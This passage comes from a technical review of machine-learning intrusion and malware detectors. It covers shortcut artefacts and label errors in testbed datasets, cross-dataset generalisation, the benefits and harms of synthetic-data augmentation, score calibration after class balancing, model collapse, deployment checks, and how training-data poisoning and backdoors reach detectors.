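| Artificial diversity | share of TCP packets sent again | above 34% in Bot-IoT and 15% in CIC-IDS2017, normally at most 3% | not applicable |

The figures for single features and traffic collapse are the strongest evidence, because the comparison datasets rarely reach such values. The diversity measure is weaker evidence, since five of the 12 comparison datasets also score 0.90 or more. The two labelling measures can raise false alarms. On CTU-13, a dataset of traffic from infected machines, the port-based measure was wrong about a fifth of the time because some of the malicious traffic really does use those ports. But manual inspection supported the measure on UNSW-NB15, which contains six of the eight classes it flagged, including one called "Generic" that consists mostly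 of DNS records.

Flood (2025) later used a different measure of complexity in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* and found that the network datasets were less complex than even simple benchmarks from other fields.

Of the 38 papers, 33 accepted the dataset's labels without question and another three did so in part. None of the 38 appeared to recognise that some of the dataset's attacks had failed. Flood and colleagues inferred these assumptions from the published methods, so a team that checked its data but didn't say so would count as not having checked. Even so, 33 is a high number, given that looking at the raw packets would have revealed many of the errors.

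The flaws can also distort the results of experiments designed to test generalisation. Singla and colleagues wanted a detector to learn a rare type of attack from 100 examples, with the help of eight other attack classes in UNSW-NB15. When Flood and colleagues reproduced the experiment, the method reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary neural network. But the supposedly new attack shared many near-identical flows with the other classes. When Flood and colleagues removed the shared flows and the suspiciously strong features, the method's advantage shrank from 6 percentage points to 1.5. An ordinary network that trained for longer did slightly better than Singla and colleagues' method.

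### A shortcut that an attacker can use

Every internet packet carries a time-to-live value, which each router reduces by one. Operating systems start from different values, so the value on arrival can help identify the sender's operating system. In UNSW-NB15, the attacked machines had a different mix of operating systems from the machines that received benign traffic, at least for the "Exploits" class of attacks. The attacks also used the TCP and UDP protocols in different proportions from benign traffic. Flood and colleagues found that the protocol and time-to-live features alone separate malicious from benign flows with 98% accuracy.

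Misleading signals in testbed datasets affect research on evasion as well as detection. Sheatsley and colleagues used UNSW-NB15 to test AJSMA, a method that computes which features of an attack flow to change so that a neural network classifies it as benign. AJSMA needs access to the model's internal calculations and follows rules about which combinations of features are allowed. Flood and colleagues compared it with a much cruder attack that needed no access to the model. They changed the protocol and time-to-live features of every attack flow to resemble benign traffic, a change the same rules permitted.

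| Model under attack | AJSMA, average success | Simple change of features |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on which AJSMA prepared the attack | 100% | 100% |
| Other neural networks | 79.0% | 100% |
| Decision tree | 16.6% | 100% |

The two columns do not come from exactly the same test, because Flood and colleagues could not fully replicate the original evaluation. The result also applies only to feature space. Many attacks need a TCP connection and would stop working over UDP, so changing a row of the dataset does not necessarily produce a working attack. The experiment nevertheless shows that researchers cannot use UNSW-NB15 to tell whether one evasion method is better than another, since the simplest one already succeeds every time.

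If a company trains a detector on UNSW-NB15 and gets 98% accuracy, much of that score may come from recognising the operating systems in the testbed. On the company's own network, the type of machine is a poor indicator of whether it is under attack, so the detector will flag harmless traffic to some machines and miss attacks on others. The dataset is also public, so an attacker can look for this shortcut in advance and avoid it without changing what the attack does.

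Some shortcuts rely on features that the attacker fully controls. For one class of web attack in the ISCX 2012 dataset, a random forest achieved a near-perfect F1 by relying mainly on the total number of bytes sent in each direction. Flood and colleagues altered these totals without any guidance from the model, and its score fell quickly. They suggest using such changes as a routine check, because if small, unguided changes to an important feature defeat the detector while the attack stays the same, the detector has probably learned a shortcut.

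### Errors in CIC-IDS2017 and their correction

Artefacts can also arise after recording, when software turns packets into flows and labels them. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, traced this process for CIC-IDS2017 and found errors at most steps.

The first concerns how TCP connections end. Each machine transmits a packet marked FIN when it has finished sending, and the connection closes only after both have done so. CICFlowMeter, the tool that built the flows, closed a flow at the first FIN. The remaining packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label. An attack connection of 12 packets might appear as one flow of 10 packets and another of 2, both labelled as an attack. Engelen and colleagues call these leftover flows TCP appendices, and they made up 25.9% of the dataset. They contain nothing malicious, but a random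 forest could tell the appendices of different attacks apart because their header lengths and similar details depended on the attack tool.

The labels were also flawed because they depended only on machine and time, not on what a flow contained. Most flows labelled as password guessing or cross-site scripting on websites carried no data from the attacker. The botnet class should show infected machines talking to the server that controls them, but the server refused two out of three connections. The classifier had learned to recognise botnet traffic partly by the packets that signal a refused connection. The testbed's version of the Hulk attack was ineffective because it let the server close each connection at once instead of keeping it occupied.

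Engelen and colleagues repaired CICFlowMeter, rebuilt the flows from the original packets, and added a new label, "attempted", for attack flows that carried no data from the attacker. In their tests, they counted these flows as benign.

| Class | Flows, original | Flows, corrected | F1, original | F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
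| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Slow HTTP denial of service | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Weighted average of all classes | | | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weighted average did not move, because the huge benign class and the large attack classes dominate it. A researcher who reported only that figure would not have noticed that the original detector missed more than half of the botnet flows. After the correction, the model also began to rely on the time between packets for the slow denial-of-service class, which is sensible because these attacks work by sending data slowly. Even the F1 for that class does not show this change.

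Some of the improvement comes from making the task easier. A botnet connection that the server refuses is hard to recognise as malicious from one flow, and the detector no longer has to do so with the corrected dataset. Removing this requirement is reasonable for a system that judges flows one by one, but an organisation would still want to know that an infected machine keeps trying to reach its controller. Results for the rarest classes also mean little, since the SQL injection score comes from only three test flows.

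In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022), Liu, Engelen and colleagues reported many further errors in CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, including faults in the attacks, features, labels and documentation. They released a recreated dataset and published the labelling rules for the first time. Several versions of the same dataset are therefore in circulation, and scores on different versions cannot be compared directly.

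Flood and colleagues' re-analysis of CADE, a method for detecting attack types absent from training, shows how much the version matters. CADE's original test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 included the time of each flow. The laboratory ran its attacks in short, fixed periods, so the clock time revealed many of them.

| Unfamiliar attack | F1, original data with time | F1, original data without time | F1, corrected data without time |
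|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Hulk denial of service | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Flood and colleagues describe CADE's performance as severely degraded in all but the original set-up, but their results are better than that suggests. With correct labels and no timestamp, CADE still recognised two of the three attacks almost perfectly, though it failed completely on the third. In the original data, wrong labels had made infiltration almost impossible to detect without the timestamp, which hid the problem.

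Correcting a dataset's labels does not make its traffic more varied. In *Castles Built on Sand*, D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023) tested 17 security datasets with a very simple model. It makes one comparison per feature, such as whether a flow's average packet size exceeds a fixed value, and averages the results from all useful features. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious flow scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on every attack class tested in Engelen and colleagues' corrected CIC-IDS2017. D’hooge and colleagues conclude that the corrected version "remains a trivial dataset to classify".

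D'hooge and colleagues obtained a lower score by mixing sources. On distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines attack together, the simple model scored 1.00 on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 but 0.84 on a collection of such attacks from three related datasets. They had also removed known shortcut features from the collection, so its greater variety explains only part of the difference. Not every dataset is easy for the model, which did no better than guessing on CTU-13. They attribute this to the few remaining features having almost the same values in both classes.

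### Training on one network and testing on another

A shortcut raises a detector's score only if the test data contain it too. Testing the detector on a dataset from a different laboratory is therefore a simple way to find out how much it has learned about attacks in general.

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, trained a random forest on UNSW-NB15 and on TON_IoT, and tested it each time on both datasets. When they trained and tested it on the same dataset, its accuracy was 95.08% for UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% for TON_IoT. Accuracy fell to 38.07% when they trained it on UNSW-NB15 and tested it on TON_IoT, and to 39.54% in the other direction. Part of the fall may have occurred because the cross-dataset tests could use only the seven features that the datasets share. The paper gives no same-dataset result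 with those seven features, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall came from the change of network.

Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, reached 77.79% accuracy on TON_IoT after training on UNSW-NB15, but a detector that flagged every flow would have scored about the same. Its precision of 77.90% and recall of 99.82% imply that about 78% of the test flows were attacks and that the model flagged nearly every flow, so its accuracy doesn't show that it transferred well.

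Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) looked directly for the shortcut in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*. They trained four small models on one dataset of industrial internet-connected devices and tested them on two others. To stop the models from memorising port numbers, they replaced each number with one of four broad categories, but the categories still provided a shortcut. The two best models relied heavily on them, and the most influential category was 96 times as common in the training dataset's attack traffic as in that of one test dataset, and 435 times as common as in that of the other.

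Hakim and colleagues also found that the mix of test data changed which of the two unfamiliar networks appeared harder. One did when there were equal numbers of attack and benign flows, and the other did with the datasets' natural mix, in which attacks made up 10.6% and 7.3% of the flows. The comparison is also uneven because one dataset lacked TCP flags, and the researchers had to fill those features with zeros. Some models recovered well after further training on a small labelled sample from the new network, but others did not, so a buyer cannot assume that a little local data will solve the problem.

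A detector trained on several datasets can still perform poorly on a new one. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net*, a 2026 paper on detecting botnets among internet-connected devices, combines five datasets. It reports that its detector had an F1 of 0.8296 when all five contributed to training, but an average of only 0.5577 when one dataset was left out of training and used for testing. The detector's design put it at some disadvantage in the second test, because one of its inputs identifies the dataset and had no training for the missing one.

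Real differences between networks contribute to these failures, as well as artefacts. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that every network has its own users, layout and equipment, and that the same attack is likely to produce different traffic on different networks. A detector trained on one network would therefore lose some accuracy on another even if both datasets were perfect recordings. A cross-dataset test measures both effects together, and separating them requires the kind of feature analysis that Hakim and colleagues carried out.

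Flood and colleagues recommend against training and testing on the same attack class from the same dataset. They also ask researchers to explain how each important feature relates to the attack, and to consider discarding features that work inexplicably well. Their main advice to testbed builders is to vary the conditions on purpose. They repeated the denial-of-service traffic with 60 combinations of page size (1 to 10 megabytes) and connection speed (1 to 50 megabits per second). In the most uniform group, the share of sampled pairs that were nearly identical fell from 98% in the Hulk class of CIC-IDS2017 to 62% in the new data.

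Another approach is to build expert knowledge into the model. Flood expressed expected properties of attacks as formal rules and trained detectors to obey them. He reports that this improved accuracy on other datasets by more than 35%. This approach depends on experts knowing in advance what should distinguish an attack.

### Why the datasets remain in use

Flood and colleagues stress that a design smell is a warning sign and does not by itself invalidate a study that uses the affected data. The datasets contain genuine attack traces, and some research does not depend on the flawed parts. For example, incorrect attack labels should matter little to a study of how to identify operating systems from their traffic. Flood and colleagues also relied on judgement for some of their criteria and did not ask the datasets' creators to confirm the findings.

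Researchers also have a practical reason to keep using old datasets, since they need published scores to compare a new detector against. Before their cross-dataset test, Hossain and colleagues compared their same-dataset results with those of nine earlier papers and reported that theirs were mostly higher. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that even these comparisons are often unsound, because many datasets have no fixed split between training and test data and each team makes its own.

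Papers still present high scores on the same datasets as evidence of progress. *From Detection to Response* (2026) reports 99.84% accuracy on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 95.30% on UNSW-NB15, and takes the second figure as a sign of strong generalisation. But the researchers adjusted how they balanced the training data for UNSW-NB15, which suggests that they trained the detector on that dataset as well. If so, in both tests the detector had already seen traffic from the laboratory that produced the test data.

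## When generated data improve a detector and when they degrade it

Augmentation means adding generated records to real training data, usually to give a detector more examples of a rare attack. A generator's only information about an attack comes from the records it was fitted to and its built-in assumptions about how records vary, so it can produce plausible variations on recorded examples but not a technique that nobody recorded. These variations may help a detector draw a better boundary between malicious and benign items.

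Kanchi and colleagues reviewed 35 security papers and found that 20 reported limited or biased training data. They tested six existing generators and their own, Nimai, on seven tasks from published work with such problems. They describe the data as coming from real threats, although the operating-system task cites the testbed dataset CIC-IDS2017.

For each task, they kept the original classifier and its settings, and generated enough records to make every class as large as the largest one. They repeated each run with ten random seeds and reported the relative change in F-score:

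change = (*F*_augmented − *F*_real) / *F*_real.

Gains are relative, so a rise in F-score from 60.5 to 80.2 is a gain of 32.6%. The F-score covers only the malicious class in the route-hijacking and Tor tasks, and is an unweighted average over all classes in the other tasks. Kanchi and colleagues treat a change as unreliable if its standard deviation across trials is at least as large as its mean.

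| Task | Training records | F-score, real data only | Best generator | Worst generator that produced data | SMOTE (interpolation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that repeatedly hijack internet routes | 180 | 60.5 | +32.6% | −71.7% | +12.6% |
| Cryptocurrency-mining malware on connected devices (IoT) | 43,866 | 74.2 | +17.4% | −38.0% | +14.2% |
| Malware families, Microsoft data | 434 | 84.0 | +14.3% | +6.9% | no reliable change |
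| Malware families over 12 months (BODMAS) | 752 | 33.6 in the worst month | +59.4% | −35.6% | −9.6% to +1.8% |
| Malware traffic sent through the Tor anonymity network | 8,115 | 43.9 | +16.4% | −21.8% | no reliable change |
| Operating systems recognised from traffic | 8,271 | 75.5 | no reliable gain | −0.7% | no reliable change |
| Privacy categories of web cookies | 21,046 | 71.9 | no reliable gain | no reliable loss | +2.2% |

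The hijacking task had the least data. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which internet addresses they can reach, and a hijacker announces addresses that belong to someone else. Only 17 of the 180 training records described hijackers. Nimai raised the F-score to about 80, while GReaT, a generator based on a language model, lowered it to about 17. Three other generators also made the detector worse. The results varied little across the ten trials, but only the random seed differed between them. Every trial used the same 17 hijackers, so the small variation does not show that a different 17 would give similar results.

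On the IoT task, a diffusion model called TabDDPM generated no malicious samples, and the resulting classifier labelled everything benign. The classifier's average F-score was still about 46 because the benign class contributes half of the average. GReaT was impractical for this task because a single pass through the training data would have taken about 5,714 hours, or nearly eight months. SMOTE did better than every generator except Nimai, so most of the available gain did not require a generative model.

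Kanchi and colleagues deliberately made the Microsoft malware task difficult by keeping only 434 of the 10,868 training files. Training on this small set gave an F-score of 84%, while earlier researchers had reached 98%, about 17% higher, with the full set. Data from the best generator raised the score by 14.3%, which recovered much of the loss but was slightly less than the gain from real files.

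### Recovery from concept drift

In the BODMAS task, the detector learns five malware families from one month's files and then classifies files from the following 12 months. Data generated from the training month alone improved the F-score in eight of those 12 months, raising it from 36.4 to 58.0 in month 5. No generation method helped in the other four months, and in month 12 most methods clearly lowered the score.

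Nimai produces a record close to a real one by blanking out part of the real record's compressed version and filling in the blanks. If it blanks out everything, only the class label guides the result, and the records vary more widely. Staying close to real records worked best on the hijacking and IoT tasks, while wider variation was usually better on BODMAS. Kanchi and colleagues suggest that wider variation is more likely to cover the region into which new malware has drifted.

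They also combined both methods to update a detector after drift had begun. They sampled files from a later month, selected the ones the detector was least certain about, and used their true labels. Nimai then generated five variations of each newly labelled file, along with more varied records to balance the classes.

| Training data | New labels | F-score, month 5 | F-score, month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
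| First month only | 0 | 36.4 | 33.6 |
| First month and data generated from it | 0 | 58.0 | 43.1 |
| First month and newly labelled files | 64 | 34.4 | 33.4 |
| First month, newly labelled files and generated data | 64 | 59.8 | 53.9 |

The 64 labelled files had no useful effect alone, probably because they were too few to change the model. Together with generated variations, they clearly improved the result for month 6. For month 5, a statistical test found no difference between this approach and the method that needed no new labels.

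The figures in the last row are also the best of several attempts, and come from labelling files from month 3. When Kanchi and colleagues labelled 49 files from month 2 instead, the F-scores were 42.8 and 37.8, lower than without any new labels. A defender would not know in advance which month to choose. The combined method also brought no improvement in the remaining ten months.

### How augmentation does harm

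A generator can weaken a detector even when it reproduces every class, by leaving out a variant within one of them. Suppose that 10 of 100 recorded attacks belong to an unusual variant, and a generator adds 900 attacks that don't include it. The variant's share of the attack class falls from 10% to 1%, so fitting it does less to reduce the average training error. Counting the attacks would not reveal the problem, because the total rises from 100 to 1,000.

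Generators also reproduce labelling errors. Kanchi and colleagues tested this by relabelling 20% of one class in the hijacking data as the other class. When they relabelled benign networks, about 33 were added to the 17 hijackers, so two thirds of the attack class was mislabelled. The F-score without augmentation fell from 60.5 to 40.5, and augmentation methods that had improved the detector with the original labels now made it even worse.

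| Method | Change with original labels | Change with switched labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nimai, close to real records | +32.6% | −14.0% |
| Nimai, guided by class only | +27.7% | no reliable change |
| CTAB-GAN+ (a GAN) | +14.8% | −25.4% |
| SMOTE | +12.6% | −37.4% |

The paper's main text gives 37% as the largest loss for the generative methods, but its appendix shows that this loss came from SMOTE. SMOTE is especially vulnerable to wrong labels because it adds new records between a mislabelled record and its neighbours and gives them the same label.

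When classes overlap, balancing them with generated records can cause false alarms even if every label is correct. The Tor task has 1,183 malware records and 6,932 benign ones, so balancing multiplies the malware by almost six. Suppose 100 of the original records have nearly identical features, and 20 are malware and 80 are benign. A detector trained on the original data would classify the whole group as benign. After balancing, the group would contain about 117 malware records and 80 benign ones, but still no feature that separates them, so the detector would flag the whole group. At the original proportions, that means four false alarms for each real detection.

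Kanchi and colleagues diagnose overlap partly from a two-dimensional plot of the Tor data. This is weak evidence, because classes that overlap in a plot can still be separable with all 175 features. Data from one generator, REaLTabFormer, did produce a 16.4% gain on this task, which Kanchi and colleagues attribute to a rule that stops training before the model fits the data too closely. The cookie data provide firmer evidence of conflicting classes, because 3,707 training records have the same features as a record with a different label, a contradiction that no generator can resolve.

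Sparse records, in which most features are zero, are also hard to imitate. In the cookie data, 98.66% of values are zero, so a record averages about 23 non-zero values out of 1,689. A generator that produced only zeros would get almost every value right but lose all the information. The evidence that sparsity causes the poor results is limited. Kanchi and colleagues reduced the operating-system task to five easily separated classes and still saw no gain. However, they report this test only for SMOTE, which had a small gain on the even sparser cookie data.

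When the real sample is very small, augmentation can also reinforce coincidences. If 12 of the 17 hijackers happen to share a property that has nothing to do with hijacking, a faithful generator will reproduce that property in about the same proportion of the new records. The balanced training set then has some 115 examples of the coincidence instead of 12, and the learning algorithm treats it as a well-supported rule even though the number of independent observations has not increased.

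Kanchi and colleagues examined 50 test items from each of the hijacking and IoT tasks to find out why augmentation sometimes works. The detector had classified these items correctly only after augmentation. The features behind these decisions had become less lopsided in the training data and more varied, with entropy rising by 37% on the IoT task and 175% on the hijacking task. This is consistent with the generator filling gaps around the real examples. But the analysis covers only successes, and random noise would also raise entropy, so a defender cannot use entropy to predict whether augmentation will help.

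Whether generated data help depends on the detector as well as the data. *GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (2026), a paper on augmentation with a GAN, tested neural networks on attack types absent from their training data. For attacks that give an outsider access to a machine, augmentation lowered one model's area under the ROC curve (AUC) from 0.651 to 0.574 and raised another's from 0.551 to 0.600. For attacks that probe a network, the first model's AUC rose from 0.725 to 0.764, but its recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 44.9% to 39.5%. Most of these changes are within about one standard deviation, but the probing result illustrates why a higher AUC need not mean more detections at the false positive rate an organisation can tolerate.

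### Training without any real data

Some organisations would like to train on generated data alone because the real data are confidential. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) proposes training detectors on generated copies because the law requires investigators to preserve original evidence unchanged. The paper compares three kinds of training on three datasets, always testing on real traffic.

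| Dataset | F1, real data only | F1, generated data only | F1, mixed data | Average Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Kitsune | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

Vela and Pellicer emphasise the score of 0.96 on CIC-IDS2017, a dataset on which D'hooge and colleagues got almost perfect scores by comparing single features with fixed values. A detector can therefore do well there even if the generator preserves only a few single-feature differences between attacks and benign traffic. On UNSW-NB15, the detector trained on generated data missed about 80% of the attacks. On Kitsune it caught them all, but its published accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 94% of the benign flows. Kitsune has the smallest average distance between real and generated features, so this standard check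 would have ranked the worst training data as the best.

Vela and Pellicer attribute the failures to too few features and suggest a minimum of about 30. Their results contradict this, because UNSW-NB15 has 45 features. They also name two generators in different parts of the paper, which makes the failures harder to interpret.

Training on mixed data did no better than training on real data on any of the three datasets, and did much worse on CIC-IDS2017. Vela and Pellicer attribute the drop to the share of benign records, which was 78% in the mixed training set and 60% in the generated one. This probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because benign flows also form a large majority of the original CIC-IDS2017, and the detector trained on real data scored 0.97 there. An experiment with the same class shares in every training set would show whether they caused the drop.

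*Generative AI for Encrypted Traffic Analysis* (Patel, Garg and Cherukuri, 2026) reports a smaller loss. Its classifier reached 99.8% accuracy after training on real traffic and 93.1% after training on generated traffic. However, the labels it learned to reproduce came from an algorithm called Isolation Forest, not from known attacks. The algorithm marked the most unusual 10% of flows as anomalies, so calling every flow normal would have been about 90% accurate, and 93.1% is only a small improvement on that.

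The generator was also simple. It mostly placed new records around cluster centres, and made 30% of the normal records by adding a little noise to real ones. Patel and colleagues do not say whether they withheld the test flows from the generator in the synthetic-only experiment. If they did not, the classifier trained on near-copies of some test records. They also tested mixed training, but report no number for it in the text.

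Neither study supports replacing real data that an organisation can lawfully use. The UNSW-NB15 and Kitsune results suggest that real records can protect a detector from poor generated records, but do not show that the generated records improve it.

### What balancing does to a detector's scores

Many products present a detector's score as a probability. Balancing the classes changes what that probability means, even if the generated records are perfect. Let π be the share of malicious items. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item with features *x* is malicious are

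P(malicious | *x*) / P(benign | *x*) = [p(*x* | malicious) / p(*x* | benign)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first bracket compares how common these features are in each class. The second contains the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone looks at the item. A model that fits its training data well learns this product with the training share, π_train, whereas the organisation needs it with the real share, π_real. If each class has the same distribution of features in training and in use, the first bracket is identical in both cases. Dividing one equation by the other removes it:

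true odds = model's odds × [π_real / (1 − π_real)] / [π_train / (1 − π_train)].

Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign items gives a file a score of 0.9. The model's odds are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9, and the training prior odds are 1. If one file in 1,000 is really malicious, the real prior odds are 1/999, so the true odds are 9/999, a probability of about 0.9%.

| Score after balanced training | True probability if one item in 1,000 is malicious |
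|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

To correct a score *p* directly, let *r* = π_real / π_train and *s* = (1 − π_real) / (1 − π_train). Then

*p*_corrected = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

In the example, *r* is 0.002 and *s* is 1.998, which again gives about 0.9%. Elkan derived an equivalent correction in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), and *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) applies such a correction to the class counts in a decision tree. The correction never changes the order of the scores, so an operator who sets the alert threshold by measuring false positives on real traffic doesn't need it. It is necessary for anyone who would otherwise read a score of 0.9 as near certainty or multiply it by the cost of an attack.

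The same effect makes the F-score gains from augmentation harder to interpret. Balancing raises the scores of suspicious items, so more of them pass a fixed threshold such as 0.5. A defender could get a similar result without generated data by lowering the threshold. The experiments by Kanchi and colleagues do not separate the effect of balancing from the value of the generated records, but SMOTE also balances the classes and so provides a partial control. Nimai's lead over SMOTE was 20 percentage points on the hijacking task and 3 on the IoT task. These differences are better evidence for the value of Nimai's records than the full gains of 32.6% and 17.4%.

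The derivation holds only if the distribution of features within each class stays the same. This condition is called prior probability shift, and *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) defines it formally. Deleting benign records at random satisfies the condition, but adding generated attacks generally does not, because no generator reproduces the attack class exactly.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the correction after SMOTE on five datasets from outside security. It did not reduce calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and the observed share of positive cases, which was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after. Liu attributes this to SMOTE's effect on the distribution within the rare class. Another possible reason is that the models' predictions did not reflect the full change in prior odds, in which case the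 formula corrects too much. Elkan had already argued that changing the class balance has little effect on the classifiers that some standard methods produce.

Recalibration on real data worked better. The operator holds back some labelled real items, compares their scores with the outcomes and fits a curve that converts scores into probabilities. In Liu's test, this reduced the error to 0.026, but it left less data for training, and the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.863 to 0.835. Security operators would have to hold back more data, because attacks are rarer than in any of Liu's datasets. If one item in 1,000 is an attack, an unselected sample needs about 100,000 labelled items to include 100 attacks.

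Recalibration corrects the scores only for the base rate in the sample used for it. Standard methods do not adapt when the rate changes later (*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, 2026). If attacks become ten times rarer but otherwise stay the same, the operator can adjust the recalibrated scores with the odds formula.

### Generators trained on generated data

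Once generated records circulate in shared datasets, someone may train the next generator on them. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which each model in a series learns only from the output of the one before, and the models gradually lose information about the original data (*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises the work). *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) reviews studies that observed it in variational autoencoders, simple statistical mixtures and language models. In the most extreme form, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse, a language model ends up producing a single token.

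Rare items disappear first. Suppose an attack makes up 0.1% of the data and each generation consists of 1,000 records drawn according to the shares in the previous one. The chance that the attack is missing from the next generation is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A generator that has no example of the attack cannot bring it back, so the chance that it has disappeared rises to about 73% after five generations. This happens even if every generator copies the shares in its training data perfectly. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that systematic errors in the estimates speed up the collapse.

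The early experiments discarded the old data at each step, which an organisation need not do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse does not occur if each model trains on the original real data and all the generated data so far. In the example, the recorded attacks would stay in the training set permanently. Regularly adding new real data also prevents collapse. For security data, adding new records is better than only keeping old ones, because an archive that keeps every attack can still become outdated through concept drift.

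These results do not show how quickly a malware or intrusion detector would deteriorate. The experiments by Kanchi and colleagues, Vela and Pellicer, and Patel and colleagues each cover only one generation. Kanchi and colleagues use the term "model collapse", but for a generator that fails during its own training. The risk to security data is therefore inferred from other fields, though it is plausible because many attacks are rare.

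### Checks before deployment

A defender can detect most of these failures by testing each batch of generated data before using it in a working detector. The real data used for the test should be newer than the training data and must never have been given to the generator.

| Check | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Count every class and known variant in the generated data | A missing class, as with TabDDPM on the IoT task |
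| Search the real data for identical records with different labels | Contradictions that a generator would multiply, as in the cookie data |
| Train on generated data and test on real data | Generated attacks that do not resemble real ones, as with Kitsune |
| Train on real data and test on generated data | Generated attacks that look benign, or the reverse |
| Compare the augmented detector with one trained on real data, over several random seeds | Harm that a single lucky run could hide |
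| Repeat the comparison with SMOTE and with an adjusted threshold | Gains that come only from balancing |
| Measure recall for each attack type at the false positive rate used in practice | Losses that an average conceals |
| Compare the average predicted probability with the real share of attacks | Scores inflated by balanced training |

Training a detector on real data and testing it on generated data can give an ambiguous result. If a good detector misses many generated attacks, the missed records may be useful new variations or benign-looking records with the wrong label. An analyst has to inspect a sample to find out. In *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning*, Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026) combine this test with the reverse (training on generated data and testing on real data), statistical distances, and attempts to tell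 real records from generated ones.

The last check in the table takes little effort. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls predictions "adjusted" when their average for each class equals that class's actual share. If a detector's scores average 5% on traffic in which one flow in 1,000 is malicious, that average is about 50 times too high.

Any comparison of detection performance needs enough real attacks, but augmentation is most attractive where these are scarce. The hijacking task has a validation set of 60 records for choosing between generators. If hijackers are as common there as in the training data, the set contains about six, and each one missed lowers recall by about 17 percentage points. A defender with so few can rule out a generator that fails as badly as GReaT, but cannot reliably choose between two decent ones. It is safer to keep the existing detector unless the new one does better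 by more than the variation between runs, and to let the new one label live traffic for a while without acting on its labels.

Generated records should also carry a permanent mark and the name of their generator. The organisation can then retrain without a bad batch and keep generated records out of the next generator's training data. The mark also helps against deliberate tampering, because a batch from a corrupted generator can pass all of these checks if the harm appears only on inputs missing from the test data.

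## Poisoning the training data, and how it is detected and repaired

A corrupted generator is one way to get hostile examples into a detector's training data, but probably not the easiest. Detectors learn largely from files, labels and datasets from outside the organisation, and an attacker can supply some of these openly.

### How hostile data reach the training set

Shared malware feeds are the most exposed source. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that commercial detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs. Security companies therefore get many of them from public upload platforms such as VirusTotal. Benign software comes in so many versions and custom builds that it is especially hard to cover, which gives companies good reason to accept unfamiliar benign files.

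The labels often come from outside too, as antivirus verdicts. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several widely used datasets that rely at least partly on such verdicts, including EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024. Anyone who can make antivirus products misjudge a file may therefore be able to plant a wrong label in the training data of organisations they have never dealt with.

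Network defenders often depend on public datasets. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, describe an attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset to a hosting site such as Zenodo or Kaggle, or who imitates the original dataset's site. Several versions of CIC-IDS2017 already circulate, so few users would be surprised to find another. The attacker might instead infiltrate or bribe a data-labelling company, and so gain control over the labels as well.

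Some systems also learn from their users' corrections. If a detector trains on analysts' decisions to dismiss alerts, an attacker could provoke many harmless alerts that resemble a planned attack, hoping the detector learns to ignore that kind of activity. The US National Security Agency's guidance *AI Data Security* (2025), issued with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that organisations protect user feedback to the same standard as other training data.

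A generator of synthetic data can pass on poison from the records it was fitted to. If 2 of 100 recorded samples of a rare class carry a trigger (the pattern that activates a backdoor), a generator that preserves this proportion will produce about 200 records with the trigger when it expands the class to 10,000. An attacker who supplies the generator, perhaps as a free download, can also choose the labels and add poison to every batch. Kanchi and colleagues showed that augmentation can amplify the damage from wrong labels, which partly supports this reasoning, but their test involved no trigger. A generator that drops rare patterns might also drop a trigger.

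### Lower accuracy, chosen targets and backdoors

Severi and colleagues distinguish poisoning attacks by their aim. An availability attack lowers the detector's overall accuracy, which the defender will probably notice in testing. A targeted attack makes the detector misclassify a chosen item, such as a competitor's program, with little effect on how other items are classified. A backdoor affects any item that contains the trigger, so the attacker can use it for malware written after the detector was trained.

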